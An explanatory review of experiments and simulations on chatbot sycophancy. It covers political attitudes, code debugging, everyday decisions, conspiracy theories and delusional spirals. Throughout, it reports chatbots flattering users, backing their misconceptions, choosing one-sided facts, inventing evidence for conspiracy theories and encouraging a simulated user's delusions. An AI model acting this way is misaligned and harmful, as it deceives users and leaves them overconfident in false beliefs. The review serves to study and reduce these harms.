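*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default model, a second with a model instructed to affirm their view, and a third with a model instructed to question it. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal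 healthcare.

Iyer reports that the model instructed to be sycophantic made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty in them by 4.04 points. The disagreeable model made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. The default model did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. The instructed model's effects may therefore not appear when people use ChatGPT without such instructions.

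Four points is a small change, less than half of the simulated user's first step from 50% to 60%. But it came from one brief conversation, and people may talk to a chatbot about the same subject for months. Whether the extra certainty was unwarranted is also hard to judge, because gun control has no agreed correct answer to check it against. The participants' ratings of themselves are better evidence of overconfidence. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, though a short chat about politics gave them little reason to do so.

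The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effect of facts from the effect of validation. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, and others only expressed agreement or disagreement. People's attitudes ended up more extreme after a sycophantic chatbot than after a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. This fits the simulation, in which the choice of facts is enough to mislead. However, the experiment compared chatbots instructed to be sycophantic with chatbots instructed to be disagreeable, so part of the gap may come from the disagreeable chatbots' facts moderating people's views.

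Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. Removing the compliments might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making the evidence it presents more balanced.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested whether a default model has these effects. In the experiment, 200 people discussed content moderation, a four-day workweek and a ban on single-use plastics with GPT-5.4-mini. They used either the default model, a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic one, or an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy above agreement. In separate tests, the default model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% to 79.9% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

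Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average change did not differ significantly between the four versions of the chatbot. Everyone talked to some version, so the increase might come from spending a few minutes thinking about the topic. However, people became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% of those with the default model.

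As in the number puzzle, the default model seems to have kept people from having doubts that a more independent source would have raised, but the evidence is weaker here. When Naveed and Fain compared all four versions together and corrected for the number of outcomes they examined, the differences in how often confidence fell narrowly missed statistical significance. Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version (9.7%) than with the default one, which is odd if agreement protects people from doubt.

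People trusted the objective version less than the default model, rating it 3.73 out of 5 compared with 4.26, and found it less respectful. If users judge chatbots this way, companies have little commercial reason to offer one that makes people reconsider their views.

Agreeable AI may be unusually harmful in politics. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* presents evidence that default models improve many decisions while making people more confident, but it lists politics and conflict as possible exceptions.

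### Novices with a problem to solve

Unlike opinions about plastics, computer code can be marked right or wrong. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, one that predicted which people had high incomes and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

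Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's misunderstanding and passed this diagnosis to the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs anyway. The other had no further instructions and usually corrected the mistake. Because it received the diagnosis, it had more information than an ordinary default model, which would have to identify the misunderstanding itself.

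With the less sycophantic chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired program's score. With the sycophantic chatbot, they closed 5%, which was not significantly better than doing nothing. Results varied widely between students, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Students asked questions based on misunderstandings about equally often with both chatbots, and relied on the two about equally. But 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot ended with the student following unhelpful advice, compared with 3% with the other. One student, who said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," asked a misguided question, got irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several more turns trying to make the code run.

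The researchers also measured belief directly. Before and after each session, students rated 12 statements about the program, half of them true, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Students became significantly less attached to their wrong beliefs with the less sycophantic chatbot, but these beliefs didn't change significantly with the sycophantic one. Neither chatbot had much effect on beliefs that were already correct.

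Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their results show more clearly that it leaves them in place. Students who used the sycophantic chatbot missed a chance to correct their mistakes, but they didn't become measurably surer of them. They also didn't rate the chatbot as having made them more confident in their ideas. The number of statements students got right didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the benefit of the better one was mainly in how strongly students held each belief.

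Correction didn't always work. One student believed that a program with only six input features couldn't be overfitting, which means learning the quirks of its training data too closely. The less sycophantic chatbot explained that the program was overfitting, but the student ignored this and later rated the chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed.

Most students did not notice that one chatbot was sycophantic. Half saw no difference between the two chatbots, and another five noticed only differences such as tone or formatting. The remaining seven described something related to sycophancy, such as a lack of alternative ideas. On average, the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

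The students sensed that their program had improved less with the sycophantic chatbot, probably because they could run the code and see its score. People with a new theory of physics have no such score to check. Even with a score, some students blamed themselves, including one who thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed.

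## The case that AI advice informs people more than it flatters them

Most experiments so far have compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, or with a source that ignored what the user thought. But people who don't ask a chatbot often decide on their own, using reasons that mostly favor what they already think. A chatbot that leans towards their view could still improve on that if it also mentions facts and objections they had missed. So the fairest test would compare people who ask a chatbot with people who don't.

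### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann ran this test in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions, drawn at random from 30 that other researchers had assembled. Some had a right answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depended on preferences, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger or how to split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund.

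Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a lot or a little. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) for up to four minutes. In some conversations the chatbot was effectively a default model, told only to be friendly and brief and that it was taking part in a study. In others, it was also told to help people feel confident in their leaning. Every participant made some decisions under each of these three conditions.

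The default model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favored the participant's leaning, but while about 62% of its arguments were on the participant's side, more than a third were on the other. One participant was leaning towards signing up for many counting jobs at 25 cents each. The chatbot said this could boost their earnings, but also warned that the work gets tiring and calculated that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5, and the participant signed up for ten.

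The researchers wanted to know whether advice makes choices converge, by bringing people who lean opposite ways closer together, or makes them diverge, by driving them further apart. They put all the choices on a common scale, measured in standard deviations, and fitted this formula:

choice = α + β₀U + β₁TU + β₂TD

U is 1 for people leaning up (towards sending more money, for example), D is 1 for people leaning down, and T is 1 for people who talked to the chatbot. Each is 0 otherwise. β₁ is how far the chatbot moved people leaning up, and β₂ is how far it moved people leaning down, so the gap between the groups changes by β₁ − β₂.

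A chatbot conversation of about three minutes shrank the gap by 0.216 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the 1.03 gap without a chatbot. β₁ was −0.113 and β₂ was 0.103. Those signs would have been reversed if the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they were already leaning.

The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. Only one task showed similar evidence of divergence, and it asked people what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Convergence didn't differ significantly between moral and non-moral decisions, or between questions with a right answer and questions of preference.

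Three yes-or-no decisions inflate the overall figure. Someone who would already choose "yes" can't move further in that direction, so any wavering counts as convergence. When Conlon and Schwardmann used people's certainty instead of their choices for these tasks, the overall convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

Of 249 researchers surveyed, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would make choices diverge, and only 10.0% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found. Being asked just beforehand how sycophantic the chatbot would be may have made them more pessimistic.

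The convergence seems to come from information. It was greater when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on questions with a right answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. It wasn't greater in longer conversations, so extra time to think probably doesn't explain it. These are correlations. Arguments for and against someone's leaning moved their choice about equally, so the chatbot's mostly supportive arguments might have been expected to push people apart, yet people converged. The facts may have outweighed those arguments, or people may have discounted support they expected from a chatbot.

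### More sycophancy, and whether users want it

The instructed model was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favored the participant's leaning, and 77% of its arguments supported that leaning. One participant who leaned towards doing only a few counting jobs signed up for four after the model called the idea sensible, agreed that the work was tedious and told them to trust their instinct.

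With this model, convergence fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The extra sycophancy therefore affected people's decisions, but it didn't push them further apart than they would have been without advice.

Users in this experiment didn't prefer a more sycophantic chatbot. If they had, companies might still have a reason to build one. On five-point scales, people rated the instructed model 0.07 points less useful than the default one and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also about 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny and don't mean that people want less agreement than they get now. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people trusted a chatbot less when it put accuracy ahead of agreement.

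Conlon and Schwardmann also used their comparison of 102 other models to check whether the experiment's chatbots resembled the ones people use. In their first replies to the experiment's opening messages, about 74% of these models were less sycophantic than the experiment's default model, and all were less sycophantic than the instructed one. The default condition is therefore a reasonable guide to the first replies users get. It may be a poor guide to later replies, since nearly all the failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' simulated conversations appeared after the first one.

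### Whether the extra confidence was justified

People who talked to a chatbot also became more certain of their decisions. The table shows how each model changed the results, compared with people who decided alone:

| Outcome (in standard deviations) | Default model | Instructed to be more sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people leaning opposite ways | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between their confidence that the upper option was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
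| Size of errors on questions with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty on questions with a right answer | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty on questions of preference | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Conlon and Schwardmann see the extra certainty as a sign that people had learned something useful. The default model's results fit this reading because people made smaller errors and became surer of choices that had, on average, moved away from their initial leanings. An echo chamber would have made them surer of those leanings instead.

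But people can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. Suppose 40% of people get a question right on their own, and they are 50% certain on average. If a chatbot raises these figures to 45% and 55%, people are still overconfident by 10 points. If it raises certainty to 65% instead, they are overconfident by 20 points, even though more of them are right. The table can't show which of these happened, because a standard deviation of error can't be converted into a standard deviation of certainty.

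The instructed model's results suggest that some of the extra certainty was unearned. On questions of preference, it raised certainty significantly more than the default model did, even though it gave fewer facts and made people's choices converge less. On questions with a right answer, it raised certainty about as much as the default model, but its effect on errors shrank to an insignificant 0.04 after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Agreement alone can apparently make people more certain, and the default model also agreed with people much of the time.

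The second row of the table also shows that judging advice only by people's choices can mislead. After talking to the instructed model, each group became more confident that its own side was right, even though the groups' choices were no further apart. Someone with a flawed theory could likewise become surer of it long before they acted differently.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

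People in the decision experiment had usually formed their leanings moments earlier. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers may have defended them for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 believers to describe a theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to answer that evidence and try to change the believers' minds.

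Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A summary for journalists, Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false. These conversations therefore used accurate information to make people less confident in mostly false claims.

Later experiments have found similar effects. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Those who discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to believe it substantially less than the control groups did. A separate research group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots could also weaken conspiracy beliefs about health. People don't seem to be simply deferring to a machine, since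 Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, got comparable results when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) looked for the cause by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 people rated their belief in a theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4. The average rating before the conversation was about 82.

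| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Model told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, the one without evidence, was clearly less effective. Its replies still described the theory as false, but they relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It built as much rapport as the standard version, and across the conversations rapport was almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. The groups were too small to rule out moderate differences between the other versions. Removing evidence also removed sources and logical argument, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

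In a second experiment with 903 people, GPT-5.2 lowered people's belief in their theories by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among those who chatted about something unrelated. A single message tailored to the person's theory lowered it by 11.8 points. Relative to the unrelated chat, the reduction was 9.8 points for beliefs that people called very important to their worldview and 14.7 points for less important ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

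These results suggest that many people will revise a belief they care about when a chatbot gives them relevant evidence against it. But after talking to GPT-5.2, people's average confidence in their theory was still 65.9, and only 23% of those who had started above 50 ended below 50.

The model in these experiments also had instructions to argue against the theory, or at least to supply facts that contradicted it. A default model asked to help develop the same theory might never mention those facts.

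### Arguing people into conspiracy theories

If people respond to whatever evidence a chatbot presents, a chatbot should also be able to mislead them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about 91% of the theories as false. The models were allowed to lie unless otherwise noted in the table.

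| Model | Change in belief when promoting the theory (points) | Change when debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Overall, when the models could lie, they were about as effective at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. After GPT-4o invented evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

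People couldn't easily tell that the chatbot was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said it told them more that was new to them. They rated the two models about equally unbiased. Users' own reports, including the usefulness ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot has informed them.

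Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote the theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its ability to debunk them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could mislead people with mostly true claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the simulated factual chatbot did in the research on delusional spirals.

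Even without such an instruction, GPT-5.2 argued in 62.5% of conversations against the theory it was told to promote, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average. A model can therefore disregard an instruction to mislead, although the other three recent models mostly followed it.

Some results favored the truth. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Correcting the false claims afterwards left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, people received the correction immediately and were told outright that the first conversation had misled them. People whose chatbots agree with them in ordinary use get no such notice.

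Debunking also changed what people said they would post online much more than promotion did. It lowered the share who said they would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive promoter, raised that share by 8.8 points, an increase that wasn't quite statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they believe, which would slow the spread of a false theory without making its believers less sure of it.

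### Theories with no published rebuttal

A chatbot debunking the idea that NASA faked the moon landings can draw on decades of published answers. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested chatbot debunking when few facts are available. They recruited 472 people who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 who suspected one behind the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, in both cases within days of the event.

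Talking to a debunking chatbot lowered belief by about seven points in both experiments, compared with talking about something unrelated. That is roughly half the effect GPT-5.2 had on established theories, though the studies used different participants and theories. The conversations also lowered belief more than a list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment.

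Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot relied less on evidence. It more often urged people not to draw conclusions too early, asked what would change their minds and pointed them to reliable sources. The conversations lowered belief in a conspiracy but didn't significantly raise trust in the official account. Two months later, after a second apparent attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. Participants from the Kirk experiment showed no comparable benefit when asked about a later attack on a church.

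A theory that a user has just invented is harder still, because nobody has published a rebuttal of it. A chatbot could check a new theory of gravity against known facts, such as the orbits of the planets, but it would have to find the conflict and then choose to mention it. The debunking models had instructions to look for such problems. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the relevant facts were often simple, such as tax rates or how long a counting job takes, and participants hadn't spent months building something they hoped was true. Neither kind of experiment tested whether a default model would talk someone out of their own theory.

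The conversations were also short. Conlon and Schwardmann's lasted no more than four minutes, and in the first experiment of *Just the Facts* the model sent only three messages. In Tang and colleagues' simulated arguments, models often kept their position for the first few turns but dropped it later. The two-month follow-up of the 2024 experiments measured how long the effect of one brief conversation lasts, so it doesn't show what happens to someone who discusses their theory with a chatbot for days.

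## Why the experiments disagree, and whether users discount flattery

The same conversations can make sycophancy look harmful or harmless, depending on what researchers compare them with. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann found that the more sycophantic of their two chatbots left people who leaned opposite ways almost 0.2 standard deviations further apart than the other chatbot did. That comparison alone would suggest that sycophancy polarizes people, but neither chatbot left them further apart than deciding alone did.

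Many studies have no group that goes without a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people who got sycophantic advice about a quarrel were surer that they were right and less willing to make up than people who got advice from a non-sycophantic model. This doesn't show whether people who asked nobody would also have been more willing to make up than those who got the sycophantic advice.

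### Differences in design

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Compared with | Model | Measured | What the model could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle | Random examples | Default and instructed | Confidence, discovery of the rule | More number sequences |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | Default and instructed | Political attitudes, certainty | Facts and arguments |
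| Naveed and Fain | Model told to put accuracy first | Default and instructed | Opinions, confidence | Policy arguments |
| Cheng and colleagues | Non-sycophantic model | Instructed | Feeling in the right, willingness to make up | Little beyond the user's own account |
| Bo and colleagues | Less sycophantic chatbot | Instructed | Repaired code, beliefs | The correct diagnosis |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Default and instructed | Choices, certainty | Facts about the task |
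| Costello and colleagues | Unrelated chat | Told to debunk | Belief in a conspiracy theory | Published evidence |

Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a critical one is different from comparing it with a neutral one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that being challenged may have its own effect on people. The study therefore compared a sycophantic AI with one that stayed impartial and presented several perspectives, and added a challenging AI only in some experiments.

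Instructions can also make a model behave very differently from the one users normally see. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic version ended up giving the correct answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default model. But even the default model accepted the user's framing of a situation in about 50% of replies, compared with 20% for the version told to put accuracy first and 72% for the strongly sycophantic one. So when a study finds no difference between a default chatbot and a sycophantic one, the reason may be that both were sycophantic.

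The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. If Conlon and Schwardmann had measured only confidence, their results for the instructed model would have looked more like those of the studies that found harm.

The experiments also differed in how much the models could contribute. In the number puzzle, the chatbot could offer only more sequences, and someone advising on a quarrel usually hears only one side. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, there was nearly always a relevant fact to point out. Even the question of how much money to share with a stranger included one, a 10% chance that the money would get lost on the way. This may be why advice on questions of preference made people converge about as much as advice on questions with a right answer.

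Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more likely to want a chatbot's help on questions with a right answer than on moral ones. If people choose this way in daily life, they will often ask about things a chatbot can inform them about.

Most of these conversations may also have been too short for the chatbot's earlier messages to have much influence on its later ones. In the longer chat logs behind *The Dynamics of Delusion*, the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages was the strongest influence sustaining delusional content. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot sent only four or five messages.

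### How users could correct for slant

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people can learn from a sycophantic chatbot because they expect its sycophancy and adjust for it. They describe this in a simple mathematical model.

Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding what percentage of their savings to put in a stock fund. Ana leans towards 70% and Ben towards 30%. The chatbot's honest estimate is 50% for both, but it shifts its advice 10 points towards what each user wants to hear, so it recommends 60% to Ana and 40% to Ben. Both expect a 10-point slant, so Ana subtracts 10, Ben adds 10, and both arrive at 50%. If they each average this with their original figure, Ana chooses 60% and Ben 40%. The gap between them has halved, from 40 points to 20, even though the chatbot favored each user's side.

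Now suppose the chatbot slants its advice by 20 points and they still expect 10. Ana hears 70%, corrects it to 60% and chooses 65%, while Ben chooses 35%, so the gap is now 30 points. If the slant is 30 points, the corrected advice matches their first ideas and they don't move. Only a slant of more than 30 points would push them further apart than they started.

In general, the change in the gap is

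w × [2(β − β̂) − Δμ]

Here β is the chatbot's slant, β̂ is the slant users expect, and Δμ is the gap between the users before they get advice. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much they rely on the corrected advice. It is lower when the chatbot's information is poor or its slant is unpredictable. In the first example, the change is 0.5 × [2(10 − 10) − 40], or −20 points.

According to this model, sycophancy doesn't distort people's choices as long as they expect the right amount of it. This could explain why the instructed model, which was much more sycophantic than the chatbots people already use, produced less convergence. People who used AI tools at least weekly also converged more than people who used them less often, as they would if experience had taught them how much sycophancy to expect.

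But convergence alone doesn't show that anyone discounts flattery. If Ana and Ben took the advice at face value, Ana would average 70% and 60% and choose 65%, and Ben would choose 35%. They would still end up 10 points closer together. In this model, people who expect no slant converge whenever the slant is less than half the initial gap between them. Making the chatbot more sycophantic would weaken their convergence too. The main results are therefore consistent with users either discounting flattery or taking it at face value.

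The evidence from frequent users is also ambiguous. They found the experiment's chatbots 0.43 standard deviations more useful than other participants did. If they simply gave the advice more weight, that would also make them converge more.

People don't seem to overcorrect for flattery. About 10% of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that sycophancy would backfire, for example by being so obvious that people rethought their views. If they were right, a more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less.

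### A simulation of users who know

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, reach a less reassuring conclusion. In their simulation of delusional spirals, described earlier, a perfectly rational user trusts the chatbot to be impartial. They also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often this one is sycophantic. This user starts by treating every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then revises both that estimate and their belief about the world after each reply.

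Informed users became nearly certain of the false view much less often than trusting users. But when the chatbot could invent evidence and 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they still became nearly certain of it significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot. When 60% or more of the replies were sycophantic, the risk fell again because informed users quickly noticed the sycophancy and stopped relying on the replies.

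Moderate sycophancy is hard to notice because an impartial chatbot can agree with the user just as often by chance. If an undecided user states each of two opposing views half the time, an impartial chatbot will support the view just stated in about 10 of 20 replies. A chatbot that is sycophantic in 20% of its replies will support it in 12, on average. But an impartial chatbot would reach 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so the user has little reason for suspicion. If the chatbot is always sycophantic, all 20 replies will agree with the user, which would happen with an impartial chatbot in only about one in a million conversations.

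For informed users, unlike trusting ones, a chatbot limited to true facts was more dangerous than one that could invent evidence. With the factual chatbot, their risk was significantly above the impartial baseline once 20% of replies were sycophantic, and it kept rising as that share grew. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selective facts leave fewer signs of sycophancy than invented evidence does. A user who checks every claim and finds it true may become less suspicious of how the chatbot selected them.

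The danger therefore depends on how sycophantic real chatbots are. Chandra and colleagues use a rough estimate of 50% to 70%, taken from Fanous and colleagues' tests. But in those tests, chatbots changed a right answer to a wrong one in only about 15% of cases. Neither figure measures quite what the simulation needs, but if 15% is closer, real chatbots fall within the range in which informed users can miss the sycophancy.

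For a perfectly rational user, however, the risk is small. To go from 50% to 99% confidence in a false view, the user must receive replies that would be 99 times as likely if that view were true as if it were false. Someone with accurate expectations about the chatbot can therefore be misled this badly in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over all the rates of sycophancy they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a very small increase in risk could affect many people, because so many use chatbots.

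The two models differ mainly in how sycophancy affects information. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the chatbot adds a slant to an honest estimate, so a user who knows the slant can recover the estimate. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a sycophantic reply replaces an honest one, and the user can't recover the omitted fact. Even a user who knows exactly how sycophantic the chatbot is may learn little from it.

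The models also cover different lengths of time. Ana and Ben each receive one piece of advice, so their confidence can't affect what the chatbot tells them next. Chandra and colleagues simulate up to 100 rounds, in which the user's confidence does affect the chatbot's replies. Experiments on chatbots support this part of the simulation. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at UK AISI, a UK government institute, varied how users phrased their messages. The institute reports that chatbots were more sycophantic when users wrote "I am convinced" than "I believe", and least sycophantic when users made a plain statement with neither phrase. A user who grows surer of a theory, and says so, may therefore get even more agreement.

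In both models, people who expect too little sycophancy face the greatest danger. That leaves the question of what real users expect.

### Warnings, and users who welcome flattery

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling people about sycophancy helps. They had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable. One group saw no label, and another saw only a notice that the chatbot was AI. A third read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning and a statement that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

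The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11. They didn't significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence on them.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion, that the warnings may have had a small effect the experiment couldn't confirm. The explicit warnings reduced people's sense of being right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they reduced perceived objectivity. The researchers had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For the sense of being right, the true improvement could have been as large as 0.19 or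 0.20. Only one of the four tests of an explicit warning's influence on people met that standard.

Ibrahim and colleagues also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings failed to reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. One possible reason is that the warnings are vague. Ana can subtract 10 points if she knows the slant is 10 points, but a notice that the chatbot "may agree" with her doesn't tell her how much to subtract. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two other reasons, which are that people may believe flattery works only on other people, and that flattery may work through the feeling of being understood, which the labels left unchanged.

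Whether users notice sycophancy without a warning depends on how obvious it is. In Bo and colleagues' coding experiment, half the students saw no difference between the two chatbots. But *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people asked to rate chatbots for sycophancy easily told very sycophantic ones from less sycophantic ones, with ratings 2.32 standard deviations apart.

Noticing sycophancy didn't necessarily make people trust a chatbot less. In the same research, trust was lower when a chatbot seemed obsequious (a correlation of around −0.3), higher when it seemed excited (about 0.25), and almost unrelated to how uncritically it agreed. This is a problem if people rely on trust to decide how much to discount what a chatbot says. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted people's choices best, and flattering language predicted them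 least. Users may be discounting a fawning tone while missing the one-sided arguments that affect their decisions more.

Some users notice flattery and like it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' written discussions of ChatGPT. In about 9.5% of them, users raised serious concerns, for example that the chatbot validated harmful thoughts. In 1.3%, they said its constant approval made its feedback hard to trust, and some lost motivation when they realized their confidence rested on flattery. Others welcomed the support and compared it to psychotherapy techniques. Chandra and colleagues cite similar interviews, including one in which a user described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

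An experiment could settle the dispute by controlling both the slant and what people know about it. Researchers would choose claims that they can check but that participants can't easily look up, and prepare a set of true facts for and against each one. The chatbot would draw 50%, 60% or 80% of its facts from the user's side, depending on the condition. Before the conversation, participants would say what share they expected. Researchers would then tell a random half the real share. A separate group would not use a chatbot. Everyone would rate their confidence in each claim before and after.

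If Conlon and Schwardmann are right, participants who know the share should be well calibrated even at 80%, and the others should be miscalibrated only to the extent that they misjudge the share. Chandra and colleagues' simulation suggests that participants who don't know the share will often fail to notice a slant of 60%. If those who do know it still become overconfident, then knowing the share doesn't fully remove flattery's influence. The conversations would need to continue for days or weeks, and some should be about participants' own theories, because people may discount flattery less when they want it to be true.

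### Changing the chatbot

Developers could also make chatbots flatter less, so that users have less to discount. The simplest way is to add an instruction. Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits and to change its position only for new evidence or a good reason. With this instruction, its accuracy after repeated pressure from a simulated user was 81.9%, up from 59.6%, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. People liked this version less, but Naveed and Fain can't tell whether they disliked its tone or how rarely it agreed, since the instruction may have changed both. A chatbot might therefore be able to disagree just as often without annoying people as much.

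Users can do something similar. It helps to ask a question instead of stating a belief, as the title of *Ask don't tell* suggests. Dubois and colleagues also found that models were less sycophantic when the same belief appeared in the third person ("the user believes") than in the first. Someone with a new theory could therefore ask whether it is true without saying that they believe it or that it is theirs.

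Recent models differ a lot in how they respond to users with delusions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants read conversations with two generations of OpenAI models. One described GPT-4o as full of "delusion reinforcement, and escalation". Another wrote that GPT-5 consistently challenged inaccurate claims, though it often began with a short statement that seemed to validate them. A user who remembers only that opening might take the reply as agreement. Models from different companies also differ, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. When researchers at City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with symptoms of psychosis, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to calm the user down.

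A developer might also have the model assess the user's beliefs before it writes each reply. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated former teacher who comes to believe that a medical facility is poisoning her mother and plans to take her mother home against medical advice. By the thirteenth turn, the model that assessed her beliefs first had identified them as delusional twelve times. The researchers present the case as evidence that recognizing a delusion helps a model respond safely, but a single case can't show how often it does.

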